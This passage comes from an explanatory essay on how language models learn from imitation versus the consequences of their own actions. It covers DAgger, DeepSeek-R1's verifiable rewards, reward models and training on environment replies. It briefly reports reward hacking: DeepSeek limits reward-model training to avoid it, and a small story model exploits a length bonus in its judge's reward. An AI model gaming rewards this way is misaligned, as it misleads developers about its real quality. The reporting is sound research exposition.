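In one run shown by Ortega and colleagues, a model that treated its own pulls as evidence chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and wasn't the best. In another run the model mostly chose a different wrong arm, and in a third it happened to settle on the best one. In all three runs where pulls were treated as interventions instead, the model chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

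Language models can make the same mistake, because their own words enter the context in the same form as everyone else's. On a programming forum, someone who writes "the problem is the cache" has usually looked at the cache. A model can write the same sentence as a guess and then continue as people do after a correct diagnosis. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos.

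Applying the remedy requires knowing what the hidden factor is, and an ordinary sequence model doesn't represent it separately. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training the model differently. The learner picks a box, and the expert, who knows where the prize is, then says which box would have been right. The loss is computed on the expert's answer, while the learner's choice stays in the context. Stored records can't provide this feedback, because a record of an expert opening box 1 doesn't show what would have happened if the learner had opened box 2. Another record may begin with box 2, but the prize may have been somewhere else that time. More records don't solve this problem, even if they contain every possible sequence of events.

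If there is no hidden factor, the problem disappears. For example, if a label marks the box with the prize, the choice of box adds no information about where the prize is, whoever makes it, so the two formulas give the same answer. They also nearly agree when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

This probably explains why Lampinen's learner avoided the problem. Its expert started with a random variable and tested the rest in order, whatever the causal links were. The expert's choice of experiments therefore revealed nothing about what it knew, and the middle factor was the same for every possible set of links. When the expert later used its knowledge to pursue a goal, the record already contained the results that informed its choice. If the expert had known the links from the start and gone straight to the best intervention, the learner could have copied its confidence but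 not its knowledge.

### Small mistakes over a long task

A learner can fail even when the expert hides nothing. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so records of good driving hardly ever show how to get back from the edge. Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's mistakes can compound. One mistake puts the imitator in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. The championship version of Othello-GPT had this problem after a detour.

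Suppose that an imitator makes the wrong choice 1 percent of the time in situations from the expert's records. The task has 100 steps, and each step can cost at most 1. With ε for the error rate and T for the number of steps, the bounds on the extra total cost are

trained only on the expert's situations: T² × ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100

trained on the situations it reaches itself: u × T × ε = 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1

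The total cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100, so the first bound is uninformative. In the second, ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake at once, u is about 1. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as 100, and the second bound loses its advantage over the first.

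These are upper limits, and most tasks will produce fewer mistakes. But in some cases mistakes do grow with the square of the length, including one case that resembles teacher forcing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next output from the correct earlier ones. If it errs 1 percent of the time in training, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps once the program has to predict from its own outputs.

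Ross and his co-authors propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. The program adds these answers to the earlier data and trains the learner again on all of it.
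4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all much alike and none showed how to recover. A learner trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the learner trained only on the expert's records kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some way off and its records never showed Mario right next to one. The DAgger learner also got stuck, but it then received the expert's answer for that situation and eventually learned to get out of it.

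Both learners in the racing game got targets rather than rewards, from the same human. Only with DAgger did the learner's behaviour influence which situations the human gave answers for. Those answers were corrections, like the one the robot got in the corridor. Because so little else differed, the result is good evidence that this influence can matter by itself, without any reward.

The gain from DAgger varies with the task. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words, using each letter as a clue to the next. It recognised 83.6 percent of letters when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the program's next input, whereas steering a kart to the edge of the track changes the whole image.

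### When records are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual account is too pessimistic about imitation with the log loss, the same −ln p that language models use. An error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps means an average of one mistake per run, but the same rate can have very different consequences. If every run has one mistake at the very start and the learner never recovers, the penalty is 100 per run. If 99 runs in 100 have no mistakes and the learner gets every step wrong in the other, the average penalty is 1. The share of runs with any mistake is therefore much more informative than the error rate.

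Until the learner first departs from the expert, both are in the same situations. The chance that the learner departs at some point while acting therefore equals the chance that it would have disagreed somewhere along one of the expert's own runs, which can be measured from records. Foster and colleagues prove that minimizing the log loss keeps this chance under a limit that shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows and does not depend on how long the runs are. The bound on the total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, rather than with its square.

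The proof requires a network that can represent the expert exactly and that shares its weights across the steps of the task, as language models do. It also requires an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. The kart learner failed the first condition, since it steered by a simple linear formula applied to a tiny image, so its falls don't contradict the theorem. Human writers don't meet the last condition, because different people continue the same sentence differently. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task, and that in the worst case even asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, doesn't prevent this.

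Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained imitators of a stick figure that walks and of an Atari player on runs of 50 to 500 steps, and longer runs hardly increased the shortfall from the expert. But a small language model that had to close a string of brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings. They explain that keeping track of a longer string is harder and takes a more complex network. They are probably right, but longer tasks are often harder in practice too, so the theorem is less reassuring than it first seems.

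The theorem also offers no protection against self-delusion, because it assumes that the learner sees everything the expert's actions depend on. Ortega and colleagues observe that DAgger adds little once a learner can predict the expert's actions exactly, whereas a hidden factor misleads the learner however good its predictions are and however much data it has.

### Language models that design experiments

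In March 2025, *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* described the question in its title as "largely unaddressed". Researchers have since run several large tests. These cover the design of experiments, which Lampinen's expert supplied ready-made, but they can't isolate the effect of pretraining because developers had trained the models further before release.

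*CausaLab* (2026) explains a worry behind such tests, that a model might succeed by recalling causal facts or picking up hints in the wording. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the variables meaningless names in *Causal Discovery Bench*. The model had to find the direct causes of an outcome, using a limited budget of observations and experiments. This is hard because causes can act through one another. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A also changes the outcome, so A looks like a direct cause. To find out whether it is one, the model has to change A while holding B fixed.

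Many models rarely held the other variables fixed. Liu and colleagues examined errors across 3,802 episodes with linear effects. Of the errors they could attribute, they traced 94.4 percent to how the models designed experiments rather than how they interpreted the results. When given data from properly controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the experiments left the other variables free, it did so in 9. With a budget 125 times larger, the model's success rate rose from 17 to 78 percent, mostly because it tested more variables. Even then, it ran a controlled experiment in only 15 percent of episodes.

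Given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode, and found the right causes in 87, 73 and 40 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent without the procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. That seems too strong, since two other models that experimented properly without being told to scored only 60 and 53 percent, less than two of the three instructed models. The instructed models had surely met the idea of a controlled experiment many times in their training text, but they lacked the habit of using it. Lampinen's learner could hardly avoid acquiring that habit, because its expert experimented in every episode.

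*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic problem. A system such as a greenhouse or a data centre is producing less than it should, and the model has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will repair it, and at what setting. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so a model that relies on what it has read about greenhouses will often go wrong. They accepted an answer only if the repair worked and the model explained the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43 percent of cases, the best result among 12 models, and the worst model never succeeded.

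Because every experiment ran on a simulator, Chen and colleagues could see where each attempt failed. Most of the models with public weights tested a relevant control on its own in fewer than half of the cases. The two GPT-6 models tested one in the right direction almost 90 percent of the time, but tried a repair that worked in only about half of the cases. Their failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Once a model had seen a repair work, it recommended that repair 95 percent of the time, so the hard part was finding one that worked.

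Limited memory was part of the problem. In the standard version, a model received only the latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its success rate rose to 56 percent, from 41 percent in its first run.

A simple program was also nearly as good at finding repairs as the best model, GPT-6 Astra. It ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output, then tested them. Its repairs worked in 51 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for Astra, though it was poor at explaining the cause. Correlation is a reasonable way to choose what to test first, as long as the test is then run.

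Test results help a model only if it uses them. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) in which language models chose genes to alter and molecules to try. When the researchers shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the experiments that had produced them, the models performed about as well. The models could act and received real results, but they seem to have based their choices mainly on what they already knew.

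## Rewarding a model's own answers with stored solutions, tests and judges

A model can get rewards for its own actions and still learn only from text stored in advance. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a training method, called Reinforcement Pre-Training. The model reads a passage from a corpus, writes out some reasoning, and guesses how the passage continues. It gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

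### Reinforcement learning with the corpus as the answer key

The corpus was 4,428 competition-level mathematics problems with their solutions. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step, and used a smaller model to pick out hard-to-predict tokens. The larger model made eight attempts at predicting each of these tokens. A guess could be longer than one token, but it had to match the text exactly and end at a token boundary.

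In one example, a lesson on vectors reaches the words "we can go over some". The model's reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates for the next word, because teaching materials often give steps or examples after a formula. The model is reasoning about what the lesson's writer would put next, which is what Sutton says language models predict.

Dong and colleagues measured how often the model's guess was right, on tokens of increasing difficulty:

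| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The rise from 3.3 to 45.1 percent overstates the method's benefit. The starting model probably failed partly because it misunderstood the unusual task, since some rewordings of the instructions roughly doubled its success rate. The first row is a fairer baseline, and the improvement over it is at most about four percentage points. With that improvement, the trained model matched a model more than twice its size that predicted tokens directly, but it had to write a passage of reasoning for every token it predicted.

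Another comparison trained the same starting model on the same corpus with the ordinary loss. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the starting model scored 51.2 percent. It scored 56.3 percent after Reinforcement Pre-Training, but only 10.7 percent after more next-token prediction. The ordinary loss trains a model to produce the textbook's words immediately, so it may have stopped this model from reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement Pre-Training let the model keep writing its own reasoning. The test was small and covered only mathematics, but it suggests that training on self-generated data can make a large difference even when the answer key stays the same.

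The reward is technically a consequence of the guess, because a different guess could have earned a different reward. But the program computes the reward by comparing the guess with stored text, and it will present the same next passage whatever the model guesses. The standard is still a writer's text, as in ordinary pretraining, but the model now receives a reward instead of a target and reads its own reasoning before it answers.

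### Is imitation just reinforcement learning with a short horizon?

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel repeats his claim to Sutton that "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), with an episode one token long. If we leave out the reasoning, Reinforcement Pre-Training is almost a literal version of this, so we can compare its updates with those of the ordinary loss.

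Let y be the actual next token and p(y) the probability the model gives it. The model picks a token according to its probabilities and gets 1 if it picks y. Its expected reward is therefore p(y). Since the gradient of ln p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y),

gradient of expected reward = gradient of p(y) = p(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same step to derive the standard algorithms for training language models with rewards. The last factor is the one that ordinary loss training follows. For a single token, the average update from the match reward therefore has the same direction as the ordinary loss update, but is p(y) times as large.

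When the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", the ordinary loss pushed the score of "all" up by 0.56 and the other three down by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The match reward multiplies each of these by 0.44, which gives 0.25 up and 0.15, 0.07 and 0.04 down. If p(y) is 0.01, the push is 100 times weaker than the ordinary loss's. In its simplest form, the algorithm updates the model only after a correct guess, which then happens about once in 100 guesses, and that update is as large as the one the ordinary loss would make every time.

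*RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on the gradient of p(y), which is 1 for the match reward and 1/p(y) for the log loss. We could make the weights equal by giving the model a reward of 1/p(y) for a match, which is 100 when p(y) is 0.01. This would be a strange reward for an environment to give, because it depends on the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

The difference in weight can decide whether a model learns at all. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the ordinary loss, the classifier improved steadily. With a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, it made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, even with very many guesses per image. The researchers then averaged the reward method's updates over only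 the successful guesses instead of all guesses. With enough guesses, this version closely matched training with the ordinary loss. The photographs and labels were the same throughout, so whether the signal came from the world cannot explain why the original reward method failed.

The match reward and the log loss also favor different predictions when a passage can continue in more than one way. Suppose that 60 percent of writers continue a sentence with one word and 40 percent with another. The average log loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The expected match reward for those probabilities is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the model instead gives the first word a probability of 1, the expected reward rises to 0.60, but the average log loss becomes infinite because the model gives zero probability to a word that 40 percent of writers use.

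So the log loss trains a model to reproduce the proportions of answers in the text, while the match reward trains it to always give the most common answer. The chess networks that always picked the most probable move had the same weakness. If 60 percent of forum posts recommend a fix that doesn't work and the other 40 percent are right, the match reward trains the model to stop giving the right answer.

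Patel's phrase is correct about the direction of a single update but wrong about where training leads. It is correct about both only if the reward is ln p(y), and then it just describes the ordinary loss. In either case, the model's guess does not change the next passage.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and stored solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a stored answer key for problems whose answers depend less on the writer's choices. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model that had not been instruction-tuned. The model wrote its reasoning and then a final answer in a fixed format. A program compared the final answer with the stored answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, plus a separate reward for following the format.

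The model answered each question 16 times. The training program then compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 are right or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

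Before this training, the model solved 15.6 percent of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Afterwards it solved 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when the researchers took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. The average human competitor did much worse. The model also began to write far longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

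The model may well have seen such examples during pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

As in Reinforcement Pre-Training, the answers existed before the model wrote anything, and the next question didn't depend on the model's answer. But a competition problem normally has one correct answer, whereas a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a model can earn the reward by a method that nobody has written down, which imitation training would penalise, or through a mistake that happens to give the right number.

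### Running the program and checking the proof

For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code on a set of test cases. The test cases were fixed in advance, but the model's program and its results were not, so DeepSeek had to run the program to see what it did. The result is a consequence of the model's code in the same sense that the ValueError was a consequence of the programmer's code.

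Many tests still contain a stored answer. A test for the programmer's script might check that it prints 212.5, which somebody worked out earlier. Other tests don't need one. A test for a program that sorts numbers can check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would also pass, so a careful tester checks that no numbers are missing too. In both kinds of test, the computer runs the program and the result is judged by a standard that the test's author chose.

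DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated possible test inputs for more than 7,600 contest problems whose official tests were not public. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected ones that caught known incorrect solutions.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. That is true of proofs in ordinary prose, but a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if nobody has proved the theorem before. AlphaProof learned from rewards based on such checks. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determined who won in AlphaGo Zero's games. The check doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to get that right.

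People can also use a checker without training anything. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem in quantum computing, using a system that ran one of Anthropic's models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the proof had a certificate from Lean. The certificate showed that the proof was valid, but it would be a training signal only if developers used it to update a model's weights.

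### Judges in place of tests

Nobody can write a test for whether a letter of condolence is kind. For tasks like this, developers usually use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, and the two scores determine its prediction:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the network predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will choose A. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The reward network therefore learns by predicting a fixed record of human behaviour, with the same kind of loss as pretraining.

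Training then raises the scores of the language model's own answers. Lambert explains that it usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. The language model's answers affect its score, but the reward model scores only the text, like the expert who scored the cake recipe without baking it. If people wrongly preferred confident medical advice, the reward model will also score it higher, and the score won't be corrected by whether patients recover.

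A model under training can also find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. To avoid this, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without reward models. It did use them for the later model, DeepSeek-R1, which had to write well on general topics. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on preferences might lead to reward hacking.

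According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge helpfulness. It compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, since judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained the reward model on them. In the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent, while its score on the mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that such judges rate highly.

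In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested how far a judge can replace pretraining. They trained a small language model on up to 900 million words, then had it continue the same story opening, about a faraway land, roughly 331,000 times. A larger teacher model gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model's reward combined these points with a bonus for length.

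A version pretrained on 90 million words scored higher after this stage than one pretrained on 500 million words without it. The stage used one million words of input, so Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that these improved storytelling as much as another 410 million words of pretraining.

This comparison favors the method. The million words count only the repeated opening, not the 20 million words that the small model generated or the text used to train the teacher. The feedback stage took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10. The improvement was also measured with scores from the same teacher whose scores the model had been trained to raise. A separate test of keeping track of objects in a text provides some independent evidence of progress, with the score rising from 30.3 to 33.1 percent for the version with the most pretraining.

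The length bonus shows how a weak model can exploit a judge. A story of the maximum length could earn up to 29 percent of the total reward for its length alone. The version pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still gave them almost no reward. The model could not write stories good enough for the teacher's scores to help it improve.

### How little a pass or fail tells

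A target gives the model much more information than a reward when the model is usually wrong. We can measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, the most it can learn on average from hearing "pass" or "fail" is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the program instead returns the correct answer, and the model had assigned that answer probability p, the model receives −log₂ p bits of information.

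| Chance of passing | Pass or fail | Stating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

The model also gets only one result per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that generating them takes more compute than processing the same number in pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a pretraining token supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 for most of it. At 3 bits per token, a model gets up to 30,000 bits from pretraining on 10,000 tokens, but at most one bit from a right-or-wrong result on a solution of that length.

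DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The checks on correctness therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The pretraining corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, supplied about eight million times as much. Yet the model's score in the competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training.

Bits measure only the amount of information. Much of what a model learns from a token is which of several equally good phrasings the writer used, whereas a pass or fail result shows whether the model can do the task.

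A system trained on so few bits can still learn things that weren't in it at the start. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, and the 4.9 million games it played in its first three days supplied at most 4.9 million bits of results. It worked out the rest by searching through the consequences of rules it already had. A language model that reasons for thousands of tokens before each answer might also work out a good deal that nobody told it.

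### Whether the training adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with automatic checks. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Whether reinforcement learning appears to improve a model can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. It solves 2 percent of them on the first attempt, but about 92 percent at least once in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, suppose it has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem in four-fifths of the set and no chance of solving the rest. It now solves 64 percent on the first attempt, but only 80 percent at least once in 128 attempts.

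Yue and colleagues found that models trained with rewards solved more problems than the original models when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made good reasoning more frequent but did not add new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

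With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. In one set of school-level problems, an original model had solved 25 of these hardest problems and produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test.

The finding fits how the reward works. The algorithm can strengthen only solutions that the model produces, so a problem has no effect on the model when all 16 attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, all 16 fail 85 percent of the time.

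*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 reply, attributed part of the narrowing to the training objective. DeepSeek's algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves. The researchers instead used the method that had worked on photographs, which gives more weight to hard problems by averaging over successes. They trained two models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four sets of problems. Models trained with DeepSeek's algorithm again lost ground when given many attempts. The new method improved on the original model in seven of the eight comparisons.

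This is good evidence that the narrowing isn't inherent in learning from a pass or fail. It doesn't refute the larger claim, because even if the trained model solves more problems within a fixed number of attempts, the original model might solve the same problems with many more attempts. *ANCORA* (2026), which adopts the same change of objective, still describes ordinary pass/fail training as sharpening a model's sampling without necessarily expanding what it can solve.

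The measure is also doubtful for long tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero in a test of a thousand attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 99 percent, the model completes the task 82 percent of the time. The original model could already get each step right some of the time, but nobody could have used it for the task. Yue and colleagues expected that longer interactions with an environment might do more than the methods they tested.

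### Why rewards help after next-token prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model reads a string of 1s and −1s and has to give their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 otherwise. The training data contain long solutions, which multiply the numbers one at a time and write each intermediate result, and short solutions, which give only the answer.

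A model learns the long solutions quickly because each step is easy. It practically never learns to produce the short ones correctly for long strings, so its short answers are guesses that are right half the time. If a quarter of the data are long solutions, the model writes a long, correct solution a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise, which makes it right 62.5 percent of the time overall.

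If the model always picks its most probable token, it does worse. It writes the first number of a long solution, which also matches half of the short answers. The chance that more should follow is then only 40 percent, so the model stops, and it is right half the time. More generally, if a share s of the data are long solutions, this chance is 2s/(1 + s). It exceeds one half only when s is above one third, the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found.

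More pretraining doesn't solve this, because the log loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data. A model given 50 numbers to multiply was still guessing after more than 12 million examples. Rewarding correct answers changes the proportions. All the long solutions are right, but only half the short ones are, so training the model only on its own correct answers doubles the ratio of long to short each round. Starting from 1:3, the ratio is 2:3 after one round and 4:3 after two. The first round already brings long solutions to 40 percent, which is past the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent after very little reinforcement learning, and the answers became longer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had.

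By Yue and colleagues' measure, this training added nothing, because the model could already multiply the numbers correctly in a quarter of its attempts. But in normal use, the model went from being right only some of the time to being right every time. The improvement needed no contact with the world, because a program could compute every correct answer from the question.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar effects when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of long and short solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. Their proof assumes that the corpus already contains correct long solutions and that these aren't vanishingly rare. When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, before the model had learned the long solutions properly, the model's answers grew longer but sometimes never became correct.

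## Predicting how an environment responds to the model's own actions

When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from the rewards, even if the attempts produced pages of error messages. Those messages are text, so developers can train the model to predict them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. The difference is that this text is the environment's response to the model's own actions.

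### A command and its error message

Suppose a user asks a language model to add up the scores in a file. The model works in a terminal, where a computer runs typed commands and prints the results. The model types `cat scores.csv` to print the file, but the file is in another folder, so the computer prints `cat: scores.csv: No such file or directory`. If the model had typed `ls` instead, the computer would have listed the files in the current folder.

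The training program treats the whole exchange as one sequence of tokens and uses a mask to select which tokens count towards the loss. Suppose the model gave its command a probability of 0.6 and the error message that followed a probability of 0.05.

| Training task | Loss on the command | Loss on the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the command | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 | none | 0.51 |
| Predict the reply | none | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 | 3.00 |
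| Both | 0.51 | 3.00 | 3.51 |

When the model is trained to copy the command, the target is an action, which the computer's response does not affect. If the model chose the command itself, copying it also teaches the model nothing on average. Suppose it types `cat` 60 percent of the time and `ls` 40 percent. The gradient on the score of `cat` is the predicted probability minus the one-hot target, which is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 after `cat` and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 after `ls`. The average is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Developers therefore take the commands from an expert or weight the model's own commands by a reward.

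When the model predicts the reply, the target is the error message. That message is a consequence of the model's own choice, since typing `ls` would have produced a different one, and it also contains every token of the correct prediction. The answers to the three questions are therefore yes, a target, and a program that ran. If the loss covers both the model's command and the reply, only the reply's part of the loss has a consequence as its target.

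Sutton's transition model learns in this way, and his objection that a language model doesn't influence the tokens that arrive doesn't apply here.

This kind of data also avoids the problem with the hospital notes, which left out why the doctors gave the drug. A language model's command depends on the text in its context and a random draw, so if the log contains all of that text, no hidden factor influences both the command and the reply.

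Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested the idea on terminal tasks. Reinforcement learning usually puts a loss only on the model's commands, although the network also computes probabilities for the tokens in the terminal's replies. *ECHO* added the ordinary loss on those replies, with a weight of 0.05. On the benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 2.70 percent of its attempts when trained on rewards alone and 5.17 percent with the added loss. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 5.17 to 10.79 percent. The numbers of successes are small. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the smaller model went from 12 successes to 23 out of 445 attempts. A third model, which had already learned from expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.64 to 7.87 percent.

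Shrivastava and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to predict a terminal's output. They used logs in which a stronger model, not the models being tested, had chosen the commands. On tasks like those in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss per token of terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07. Training on rewards alone raised the success rate but barely changed this loss, so a model can get better at choosing commands without getting much better at predicting what they do.

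### Trying alternatives to an expert's actions

Many environments give no reward. A website, for example, may accept a form without indicating whether the entries were right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore tried learning from the environment's responses without any reward. They started from records of experts' actions, tried several other actions in each situation, and recorded what the environment did next.

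One of their environments, ALFWorld, is a household simulated in text. In one task, the agent has to put two books in a bed. The expert is at a desk and takes a book. The alternatives include examining the desk, for which the environment returns "Nothing happens." The model first learned to predict the environment's outputs after the expert's actions and the alternatives, and then learned to imitate the expert. A comparison model learned only to imitate the expert, with the same number of updates.

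| Results for an 8-billion-parameter model | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% |

Learning to predict the environment's replies improved performance in all 24 combinations of eight environments and three models. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points, with a median of about 4. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training domain, one model improved from 63.3 to 78.1 percent. The advantage lasted when Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. On WebShop, the model that had first learned to predict replies reached 91.4 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for the one first trained only by imitation.

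Another comparison helps separate the value of the replies from the value of seeing more actions. The researchers trained a model to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without predicting what the alternatives led to. It scored 53.1 percent on WebShop, improving about half as much as the model trained to predict the replies. But the training collapsed within tens of steps, and the researchers reported the best result before the collapse, so stable training might have done better.

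The model didn't choose all of the actions itself. In ALFWorld, the researchers drew the eight alternatives at random from a list of allowed actions. Like the random Othello games, random actions are a good way to learn what actions do, but they may not include the mistakes this model would make.

Some targets also differed from the environment's actual output. In the search tasks, the model summarised the documents it had found and then learned to predict the summaries. In one example from a set of file-handling tasks, the result of 16 different commands is "Cannot help fulfill the user's task", which no terminal would print. The environment still determined what happened, but a language model sometimes decided which part of it became the target.

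Zhang and colleagues also tried a method in which the replies never become targets. The model read the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, explained why the expert's action was better, and learned to produce the explanation followed by that action. On travel planning, this raised success by 12.8 to 15.0 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.9 for predicting replies. Travel plans have to satisfy many constraints at once, and a model may learn more about these from an explanation than from search results.

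### What a program does and how to repair it

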